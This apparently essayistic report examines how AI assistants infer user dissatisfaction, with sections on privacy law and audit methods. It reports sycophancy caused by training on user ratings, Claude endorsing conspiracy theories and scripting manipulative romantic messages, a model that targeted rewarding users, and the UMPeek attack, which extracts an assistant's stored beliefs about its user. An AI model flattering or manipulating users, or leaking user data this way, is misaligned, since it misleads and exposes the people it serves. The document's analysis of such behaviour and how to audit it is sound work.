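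Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so a company that stopped inferring dissatisfaction from silence and trained only on ratings could make the same mistake. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That may well be right, but a reply without a thumbs-down didn't necessarily go well, and an assistant can easily avoid one by agreeing with people.

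The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. These users seemed to like it, but a test based partly on thumbs ratings is poorly suited to catching a fault that training on thumbs ratings helped cause. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement. It trusted the users' ratings and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

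OpenAI kept using one-click feedback. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report also printed in Mint, describes a memo that Altman sent that December under pressure from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. The reporters write that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and had also significantly increased ChatGPT's daily users. By their account, Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. He may have been right, but a rise in daily users would not be evidence of that, because daily use had also risen when the model became sycophantic.

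Developers also can't count on users to object to a model that pleases them too much. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Almost eight months later, supporters were still campaigning for its return, according to IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. They were not asking specifically for the April 2025 update, which lasted only days, and many may simply have valued a warm companion. Their dissatisfaction was sincere, and they voiced it. A system that treated all dissatisfaction as a fault to remove would have brought the model back, regardless of how it affected the people who missed it.

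### Ratings before and after regret

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of its own assistant, Claude, offers the best evidence on what users approve of in ordinary conversations. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, leave a moral judgement to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers were concerned by a pattern in which Claude wrote users' romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it supplied complete scripts, with instructions on when to send them and tactics for psychological manipulation, and users accepted the wording with little or no change.

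To see how people felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually sent a message or made a choice that wasn't really theirs. Some of these users had written "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

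This is weaker evidence than it looks for OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight, because the software often identified those cases by the regret that users expressed, and people who regret something will naturally rate it badly. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. But the first finding doesn't have the problem with regret, and it is more worrying for a company that trains on immediate reactions.

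The researchers also tested whether a standard training signal would make disempowering answers more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a preference model, which scores answers during training. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not much change the share that were disempowering. The preference model therefore lacked the tilt towards disempowering answers found in users' raw ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either. This fits OpenAI's account, in which a broader reward had restrained sycophancy until user feedback weakened that reward's influence.

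Asking people again after a week or a month would catch some of what their first reaction misses, such as regret over a text message they sent. It would help less with users in the study who showed signs of having adopted a false belief, sometimes a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, because they weren't dissatisfied. They gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of those who had acted on such a belief still held it when the conversation ended.

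## What users accept and what the law allows

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Alex Kim, 2026) reports that a release included a file with the full, readable source, and that developers copied it widely before the release disappeared. Anthropic confirmed the leak, which Fortune (2026) put at around 500,000 lines. Developers found in the code a filter that searched users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", and recorded when it found them.

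### What the leaked code shows

The filter compares each message with a list of text patterns, an old technique that takes little compute and needs no language model. If a message matches, the tool sends the flag "is_negative: true" to Anthropic's analytics system. The developer Rahat Chowdhury described this on social media. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied that the signal helps the company judge whether people are having a good experience and that the team shows it on a dashboard, according to Tangermann in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*.

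Other uses are guesswork. An article on longform.social, written before its author had heard from Anthropic, suggested that the company might be checking how well users received new features, or that signs of frustration might make Claude more apologetic. Cherny's reply supports the first idea. Chowdhury and Kim both concluded that the flag did not change the assistant's behavior. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim calls the flag "just a product health metric", meaning that it tracks frustration from one release to the next.

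That is probably right, and a crude filter is good enough. It would miss the phone-bill user and flag people who swear out of habit. But if habitual swearing stays roughly constant, a sudden jump after a release suggests a problem with the release. However, Kim was reading code that runs on the user's computer, which shows what the tool sends but not how long Anthropic keeps the flags or who else in the company uses them.

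Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, is more concerned about that second stage. She told Scientific American that what a company does with such a signal is "a separate governance question" from how simple the signal is. The worry is that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and then use it elsewhere in a product, in ways users didn't expect or agree to. Bogen compares this to older internet platforms, where small behavioural cues came to shape what people saw and how companies categorised them. Nothing in the leak shows that Anthropic did this with its swearing flag, but such reuse happens easily. The Stanford chatbot team, for example, reused its detector for training.

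Some reports also described a banner that invited annoyed users to file a bug report. Agnost AI's *We Dug Into Claude Code’s Source Code* describes code that checks every message for phrases such as "not what I asked" and, on a match, offers to open a public bug report. Agnost sells this kind of monitoring to other companies, and its post presents the banner as something Claude Code's users get. Chowdhury, however, found that the prompt appeared only for Anthropic's own employees. His account is more specific about who saw it, so the safest reading is that the banner was in the code but ordinary users did not get it. If so, when the system guessed that someone was annoyed, it asked Anthropic's employees whether they wanted to report a bug but only recorded the guess for customers.

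In a September 2025 version of its *Data policies*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code logged "operational metrics such as latency, reliability, and usage patterns", without any code or file paths, and explained how to switch this off. A lawyer might argue that swearing is a usage pattern, but few programmers would have guessed that from the sentence. Anthropic was much more open about its satisfaction survey. It promises in its documentation that it will upload a transcript after a rating only if the user explicitly selects "Yes", and that it cannot use these transcripts to train its models.

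### How users react to inferences about them

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. The researchers' tool first extracted facts from a person's messages and then made inferences that went beyond those facts. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a note to her manager about sick leave, and the tool infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it classified as especially sensitive. One inference was missing, so there were 215 in total.

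People were calmer about this than one might expect. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported much more interest than distress. One described the tool as "almost like a journal". Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and the discomfort depended heavily on whether the inference surprised them:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
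|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

This is a problem for a company that keeps a mood score without telling users. Secrecy spares users discomfort only until they find out about the score, and they will be more surprised when they do.

Mistakes also bothered people. Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate and about 34 as inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the accurate ones (9%) and 22 of the inaccurate ones (about 65%). In one case, the tool inferred a habit from something a person had asked about once. These users mostly minded being misdescribed, though Munch may be right philosophically that accuracy makes an inference more intrusive. Their reaction matters a good deal for a dissatisfaction detector, because most of its flags can easily be wrong. The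 accurate inferences that upset people concerned subjects such as gender identity and unpublished research, which are far more sensitive than annoyance with a letter.

Some participants also distinguished between what they had told ChatGPT about themselves and what they had typed to get a task done. They disliked seeing a pasted job description or brainstorming for a class treated as a fact about their character. A second request for a phone-bill letter is also typed to get a task done. One participant objected less to recommendations, which are visible, than to a system that quietly changes how it talks to the user, saying "that's when it gets creepy". An assistant makes this kind of change when it softens its tone because it has classified somebody as irritated.

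Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users between June and August 2025. Their results support both sides. One participant felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot worked out reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned. But a few participants disliked sympathy that followed a failed task. One felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their irritation but not to the error that had caused it. Another had a similar experience and said it would make them less open.

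It isn't clear whether those two had stated their frustration or the chatbot had guessed it. Either way, they complained that it offered sympathy instead of fixing the problem. Most participants wanted little empathy when they were looking up facts or working, which is when a bad answer is most likely to annoy people. An assistant that detects displeasure and responds with "I understand how frustrating this must be" may therefore make matters worse, even when the user really is displeased.

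### What these samples can show

Small studies like these can show what kinds of objection people have, and why, but they can't reliably show how common those objections are. Of the 18 people, 14 disliked at least one inference. Even if they had been a random sample of ChatGPT users, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The sample wasn't random, though. The participants were mostly young, knew a lot about AI, and had agreed to put their chat histories through a research tool, so they may have been more relaxed about such inferences than most people. The 215 ratings also aren't independent, because each person gave about twelve. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot.

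Neither study included a direct question about inferred dissatisfaction. Monteiro and colleagues' inferences covered identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals, and came from their own tool, so they may differ from what OpenAI infers. A proper survey would give a large representative sample descriptions of specific uses, such as a monthly count of annoyed users, an apology, a stored label and a training signal, with separate questions about each.

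Companies have far more data, but it is mostly about behaviour. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. The first result is useful, though it depends on how the company measures trust. The second again requires interpreting silence, since a person who leaves an ad on the screen may accept it, may not have noticed it, or may have given up on closing ads years ago.

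### Advertisers and other recipients

Monteiro and colleagues found that people's preferences varied most with who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. People had chosen to deal with the AI company and felt they got something in return. They feared advertisers would exploit their weaknesses, such as trouble managing time.

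This question became practical in 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February and had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that 31 European countries would follow. The ads appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses an ad using the "context and intent" of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats, memory and the ads the person has clicked or hidden. Advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks, and never receive the conversations. OpenAI doesn't place ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics. Users can switch personalisation off, but the current chat will still influence which ads they see.

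OpenAI's arrangement is milder than the one that made the participants uneasy, because the advertiser never learns anything about a particular user. But we can't tell from the study how much this would reduce their unease. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so people who gave advertisers a low rating may have objected to advertisers receiving the information, to its use for advertising, or to both.

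OpenAI does not list mood among its signals, but it does list memory, and the profile that Willison extracted from ChatGPT in 2025 included a tally of good and bad interactions. It is unknown whether anything of that kind reaches the ad system, which might respond to frustration without it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* reports that OpenAI's advertising tools include conversion optimisation, which favours showing ads to people likely to buy. If people who have just asked for the same thing three times are unusually likely to click on an ad for a paid service, a system trained on purchases could learn to show it to them at that moment. A rule against selling mood data would not prevent this, because nobody would have created a label called "frustrated".

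Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads in most regions (Meta, 2025). TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reports that users cannot opt out. Meta excludes some sensitive topics, such as philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, but dissatisfaction with an answer is not one of them. It uses WhatsApp conversations with the assistant across its other apps only if the person has linked the accounts.

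European users get more say over personalised ads. Digiday reports that OpenAI's European policy relies on consent for these ads, and that users who refuse get ads based on their current conversation and a little context, such as location. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also reports that personalisation starts only after users opt in. European law explains much of the difference between this policy and Meta's approach elsewhere.

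### Inferred moods under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, including an examiner's comments on a candidate's script. A label such as "dissatisfied" on somebody's account is similarly an assessment of a person by somebody else, and would be personal data even if it were wrong. A monthly count of failed letters that nobody can trace to individuals would not be personal data, although the company would have processed personal data to produce it.

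The stricter rules in Article 9 cover categories such as health, religion and political opinions. They don't cover ordinary annoyance, but the court held in 2022 that information can fall under Article 9 even if it reveals something in these categories only indirectly. A system that inferred from a user's annoyance at the letter that the user was probably depressed would therefore face much tighter limits.

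A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data in this way. It can ask for consent or rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's interests, including her reasonable expectations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI on personal data. A company seems to have a fairly strong interest in finding out which answers failed, and most people expect it to check whether its product works. Keeping a record of who hides their irritation is harder to justify, because the company has a weaker interest in it and users are less likely to expect it.

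Where a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives the user a right to object. How much the right achieves depends on the use:

- If the company uses her data for direct marketing, including profiling for it, her objection is final and the company must stop.
- If it uses her data for another purpose, such as improving the product, she must give reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

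If the company relied on consent instead, she can withdraw it. She can use these rights only if she knows about the inference. The GDPR requires companies to explain their purposes and point out the right to object, but a user can learn very little from a phrase like "usage patterns" about what she could object to.

In "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that this protection is too weak. They say data protection law gives people fairly good control over the data they hand over but poor control over what companies infer from it. They cite the earlier case *YS and Others* (2014), in which the same court held that the facts about the applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. They propose that before a company draws a "high-risk" inference, it should have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for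 the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

This proposal is not law. Under it, high-risk inferences include ones that invade privacy or damage reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. A guess that somebody disliked a letter is hard to verify but would rarely affect an important decision, so the new duty might not apply at all to a company that only counted bad letters. The employee who types "great, thanks" about his manager's spreadsheet has a stronger claim to protection, because his reputation at work is at stake. A detector with the error rates in the published studies would have trouble passing the third test.

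### Emotion recognition and manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, and one of its introductory recitals lists "satisfaction" as an example of an emotion. But those rules don't cover inferring satisfaction from the words somebody types, because Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

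Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of this particular ban doesn't mention biometric data. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 nevertheless read the ban as limited to it, and draw the line in a way that matters a great deal for chat assistants:

| What the software uses | Is it emotion recognition, by the Commission's reading? |
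|---|---|
| The wording of a message | No |
| The way a person types, such as keystroke rhythm | Yes |
| Tone of voice | Yes |
| Facial expression or posture | Yes |
| Gaps between messages, or leaving early | The guidelines don't address this |

An employer's assistant may therefore infer from an employee's words that he is fed up, but not from how hard or unevenly he types. This distinction is odd, because text can reveal as much as typing does, and language models have become much better at interpreting text since the EU drafted the definition. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still decide that the workplace ban covers text too. The last row matters for methods like TRACE, which combines the timing of messages with their meaning. A company could plausibly argue that a gap between two messages reveals nothing about the user's body, since she may simply have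 left her desk.

Outside work and school, the Act allows emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk, and those who use it must tell the people exposed to it. A voice assistant that listened for irritation would fall under these rules. The Commission's guidelines confirm that a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'.

Article 5 also bans manipulation, but only if three conditions are met. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they otherwise wouldn't have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A confident paragraph that stops the phone-bill user from asking again might meet the first two conditions, but a disputed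 phone charge is hardly significant harm. The simulated therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use would be a far stronger case.

The ban covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulative only if somebody intends it to be hidden, but the Commission notes in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its developer wanting it to, for example through training on human feedback. A company therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that it had only wanted fewer unhappy users.

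The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for emotion recognition until as late as December 2027. The delay makes little difference to an assistant that analyses only text, because those duties never covered it.

### Addictive design

European regulators have also acted against products that are hard to stop using. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. In February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system. TikTok can respond before any decision, but the preliminary finding shows that regulators will treat a system that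 learns from behaviour as part of the harm, and not just as a neutral way of giving people what they want.

It is unclear whether this law covers most of what chat assistants do, including writing letters. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation does not do. The law also covers search engines, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million at which the strictest duties can apply.

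The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation in consumer products. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to the proposal, so it could not become binding for some time after that. Until then, the main tool against a companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving is probably the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to decisions they wouldn't otherwise take, and the EU has interpreted "decisions" broadly enough to include continuing to use a service.

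### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises. The FTC would have a straightforward case if OpenAI let advertisers read chats after saying it wouldn't. A company that had never promised anything about inferred moods would be much harder to pursue. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders gather information and don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

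California's privacy law is unusually explicit that personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. A stored note describing a user as someone who gives up politely would seem to qualify. Californians can stop a company from selling such information or sharing it to target ads at them across services, but this right does little to limit the company's use of the note in its own product.

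California and New York have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to have a way to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer those users to help. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires a similar protocol. It also requires operators to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. The California law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, similar to the companion apps' hints of "one more thing", but legislators removed that restriction.

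These two laws therefore require companies to look for some signs of distress, at least when users put them into words. Neither law prohibits a company from scoring the same conversation for irritation and training its next model on the score.

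## How such inference could be audited

A company can obey every law described so far without outsiders knowing what it infers about users. Most of what the public knows comes from documents that companies chose to publish and from accidents such as the Claude Code leak. An audit would have to answer four questions, because a system can pass on one and fail on another. For example, it can detect dissatisfaction accurately but reply manipulatively, or offer a harmless apology but keep a label in the user's profile for years.

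| Question | Main method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the inference right? | Compare it with what users report about their own experience | The company, or researchers with its data |
| What does the system do with it? | Run paired conversations that differ only in a cue of discontent | Anyone with enough accounts |
| Where does the data go? | Request personal data and inspect the company's records | Users, regulators and appointed auditors |
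| Is the user better off, by their own later judgement? | Withhold the response from a random group and survey everybody later | The company |

Checking accuracy requires the least new infrastructure. The company can survey random samples of users its software flagged as dissatisfied and users it didn't flag, asking both groups how they felt about the answer. Surveying only flagged users would reveal false alarms but not the dissatisfied users the software missed.

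### What automated accounts revealed about TikTok

Without the company's help, researchers have learned a lot about what TikTok infers from viewing time. They run automated accounts, often called sock puppets, and change one behaviour at a time.

In the cleanest version, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one account watch the cooking videos in its feed, then replayed its viewing record to TikTok's servers from several new accounts to create "clones" with identical histories. Over the next 200 videos, two clones kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped each one within two seconds, and two marked each one "Not Interested" after watching it.

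| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped within two seconds | 16% |
| Watched, then marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts in the first two rows differed only in how long they watched, so TikTok evidently treats a quick skip as a sign of disinterest. Each figure is based on 400 videos, and the gap between them is nearly five times its standard error. The effect was also easy to reverse. In a longer version of the experiment, when some accounts that had been skipping cooking videos went back to watching them, cooking videos took over their feeds again in all five runs.

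Feeds are partly random, so auditors need to know how much the feeds of two accounts differ when both are used in the same way. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, measured this in 2021 with pairs of identical accounts that only scrolled. Between 66% and 70% of the posts they saw still differed. An auditor who compared just one active account with one idle account could have mistaken most of that difference for personalisation.

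An audit's result can also depend on the topic tested. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared sessions in which every video was watched for 3 seconds with sessions in which each was watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant its title was. Over 50 recommendations, watching relevant videos for longer raised the total relevance score from 8.10 to 15.92 for Russia in general, but only from 5.06 to 5.75 for the South China Sea dispute. An auditor who tested only one of these topics would have misjudged how much viewing time affects recommendations.

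A test can also stop too soon. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025), test accounts rewatched and liked videos on a topic and followed their creators. Even with such strong signals, TikTok took an average of about 66 videos to start amplifying gaming and 140 to start amplifying food.

### Paired conversations with an assistant

The same method could show what an assistant does when a user seems unhappy. Auditors would open pairs of new accounts and have both accounts in each pair ask for the phone-bill letter. One account would then show discontent, for example by regenerating the answer and slightly rewording the request. The other would ask a neutral follow-up question of about the same length.

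The assistant's reply to the cue itself is poor evidence, because a repeated request and a follow-up question ought to get different replies. Auditors could learn more by having both accounts then ask the same question, such as "Will this letter get my money back?" If the assistant is more likely to give unfounded reassurance to the account whose user seemed unhappy, the cue has changed its behaviour in a way the question doesn't explain. Auditors could also count apologies, changes of model, adverts, and attempts to prolong the conversation. To test what the assistant remembers, they could put the cue in one conversation and the same question in a new one a week later.

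Auditors should also vary the kind of cue. An assistant may respond properly to "SHORTER" and still do something objectionable when a user says thanks and then asks again. To test behavioural cues such as pauses, auditors have to use the actual app, because the programming interface that most researchers use sends text without the user's hesitations or button presses. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran their accounts through the website rather than the app and later found that TikTok's own records lacked most of the likes and follows they had given, so part of their experiment may have tested signals that TikTok never registered.

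Research on privacy attacks suggests that outsiders can detect what an assistant has stored about a user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called UMPeek, which sends an assistant only ordinary requests. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant suggests vegetarian places. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then switches to a different task, such as arranging catering. If the assistant again picks vegetarian food, the attacker concludes that it has probably recorded the user as vegetarian, but rejects that explanation if it picks a steakhouse. UMPeek scored more than six times as high as the best rival attack at recovering such information.

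An auditor could use the same steps to check whether an assistant has stored "gives up politely" about a test account. But Li and colleagues present the method as a threat, because a stranger who deals with someone's assistant could use it to learn about the owner. Auditors should therefore use it only on accounts they created themselves, where they also know what the assistant has had a chance to observe.

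### How many conversations it takes

Assistants' replies vary at random, so a paired test needs many conversations. Suppose an assistant gives unfounded reassurance in 10% of neutral conversations and 14% of those with a cue of discontent. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). The number of conversations needed in each group, or arm, is then approximately

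n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.14, this is 7.85 × 0.2104 / 0.0016, or about 1,030 conversations per arm. A small research group could manage that.

However, the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only towards the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If an assistant reassures only 2% of users more often, by the same 4 points, the average rises from 10% to 10.08%. This gap of 0.08 points is a fiftieth of the original, and because the formula squares the gap, the auditors would need about 2.2 million conversations per arm.

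Auditors can avoid this by varying the kind of user as well as the cue. They could invent ten kinds of user, such as a lonely person, a novice, or someone who trusts confident advice, and run a separate comparison for each. Ten comparisons give ten chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which raises the requirement to about 1,750 conversations per arm. The whole audit then takes 35,000 conversations instead of 4.4 million. It will still miss the problem if none of the ten resembles the users the assistant treats differently, so auditors should base the invented users on complaints and on interviews with people who stopped using the product.

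The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. A thousand conversations from ten accounts with long memories contain much less information than a thousand from separate accounts. Auditors should also decide what to count before they start, since Mosnar and colleagues found that just changing how they measured similarity between videos could lead to completely different results.

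### Reading the model's picture of its user

Outside tests show what an assistant does but not what it has inferred about the user. With access to the model itself, auditors can look for the inference directly.

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. Researchers train the probe on conversations labelled with, for example, the user's age, adjusting the weights until it gives the right label. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about the user's age.

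Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used such probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B to read its internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the estimates beside the chat, updated them after each message, and let users change them. When a user changes an attribute, the software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to shift them towards the new value. This is useful in an audit because a probe might find information that the model never uses, and changing an attribute tests whether it affects the answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it did. After they set a user's socioeconomic status to low, the model replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some.

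Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six exchanges, the model's inferences about them were correct 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Even when the model is wrong about a user, the dashboard can accurately show what it inferred. One man got suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman, which is the kind of mistake an auditor wants to find. Five of the 19 participants found it uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred about them, though participants also valued being able to correct it.

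A dissatisfaction probe would work the same way if its training conversations came from users who had reported how they felt. Scripted examples could be badly misleading. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that contained explicit cues about the user in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, using a measure that combines precision and recall, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A probe trained on actors typing "this is useless" could likewise score almost perfectly on similar scripted examples and still miss the phone-bill user's dissatisfaction.

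Holmov and colleagues' own method starts from natural conversations. One copy of a model processes a conversation, and a small trained component compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second copy, which has not seen the conversation, receives only those numbers and has to answer multiple-choice questions about the user as the first copy would. Training rewards a close match, so the 128 numbers come to contain what the model believes about the user. Probes trained with this method scored about 0.7 on natural conversations. Editing the numbers also changed the model's beliefs. In one model, it flipped 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, but also 37% of the answers about other attributes, so an auditor who edited a belief about dissatisfaction couldn't be sure that nothing else had changed.

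*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also provides materials for such audits, including an open set of probing tools and 400,000 utterances balanced across emotions. But a model may represent the emotion in a sentence without inferring that its user is dissatisfied with an answer.

Probes also have the more basic limit that they examine only the language model. The swearing filter in Claude Code ran outside the model, so probing would never have found it. Auditors therefore need to know about every program that processes a conversation, and only the company can tell them.

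### Withholding the response

Suppose an assistant offers a new version of a user's letter whenever its detector flags the user as unhappy. The company can't tell from its logs whether the offers help, because flagged users were less happy to begin with, and those who accept an offer may be the ones who would have kept trying anyway.

An experiment can test whether the offer helps. The software flags users as usual but makes the offer to only half of them, chosen at random. For the rest, the assistant behaves as it would without the detector. A week or a month later, the company asks both groups whether they used the letter, whether it worked, and whether they would want the assistant to treat them that way again. The two groups were alike at the start, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the offer.

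Such surveys need large samples. If 55% of one group and 60% of the other say the assistant helped, the company needs about 1,530 answers from each group to detect the difference reliably. If one person in ten replies, it has to send the survey to about 15,300 flagged users in each group. It should also compare how many people reply in each group. If the offers irritate some users so much that they leave for good and ignore the survey, the remaining answers will make the offers look better than they are.

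A third random group would make the experiment more useful. The assistant could rewrite the letter unasked for one group, ask the second whether they want changes, and do neither for the third. This would compare the three main views of what an assistant should do by how users judge the results.

A company that trains on inferred dissatisfaction can't withhold the effect from individual users, because everyone gets the same model. To measure the effect, it would have to train one model with the signal and one without, and assign users to them at random. The test would also have to run for a long time, because Facebook's experiment with fewer penalties for low-quality posts looked good after a month but bad after two years.

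Since users' later judgement won't catch false beliefs they still hold, the survey should also cover facts they can check, such as whether the phone company removed the charge. No company should withhold help from people who appear suicidal to see how they feel about it a month later.

### What users can inspect

The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for their interviews shows what a useful display for users might look like. It gives each inference a confidence score, a sensitivity estimate, and links to the messages behind it. One inference, that a user may feel pressure to work while ill, has a confidence score of 78% and links to a message in which she offers to finish some work that night. She can then decide whether the message supports the inference.

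A company could display its own labels in the same way. The phone-bill user might see "Probably dissatisfied with a letter, 71%", with a link to her second request and a button to delete or correct the label. People who prefer not to see their labels could choose not to open the page.

Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles users in the EU to a copy of their personal data and to information about why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company expects to keep it. The company normally has a month to reply. A label such as "dissatisfied" is personal data, so the copy should include it if the company has stored it under the user's name.

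Mosnar and colleagues checked their experiment by requesting their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing history they received matched what the accounts had done almost exactly, and the same check revealed the missing likes and follows. This worked because they had their own log to compare with. An ordinary user has no list of the inferences a company has made about her, so she can't tell whether the copy she receives is complete. Test accounts would help here as well. If an assistant clearly treats a test account as unhappy in later conversations, but the company's reply to a data request contains no record of this, a regulator has a good reason to investigate.

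### What regulators and researchers can inspect

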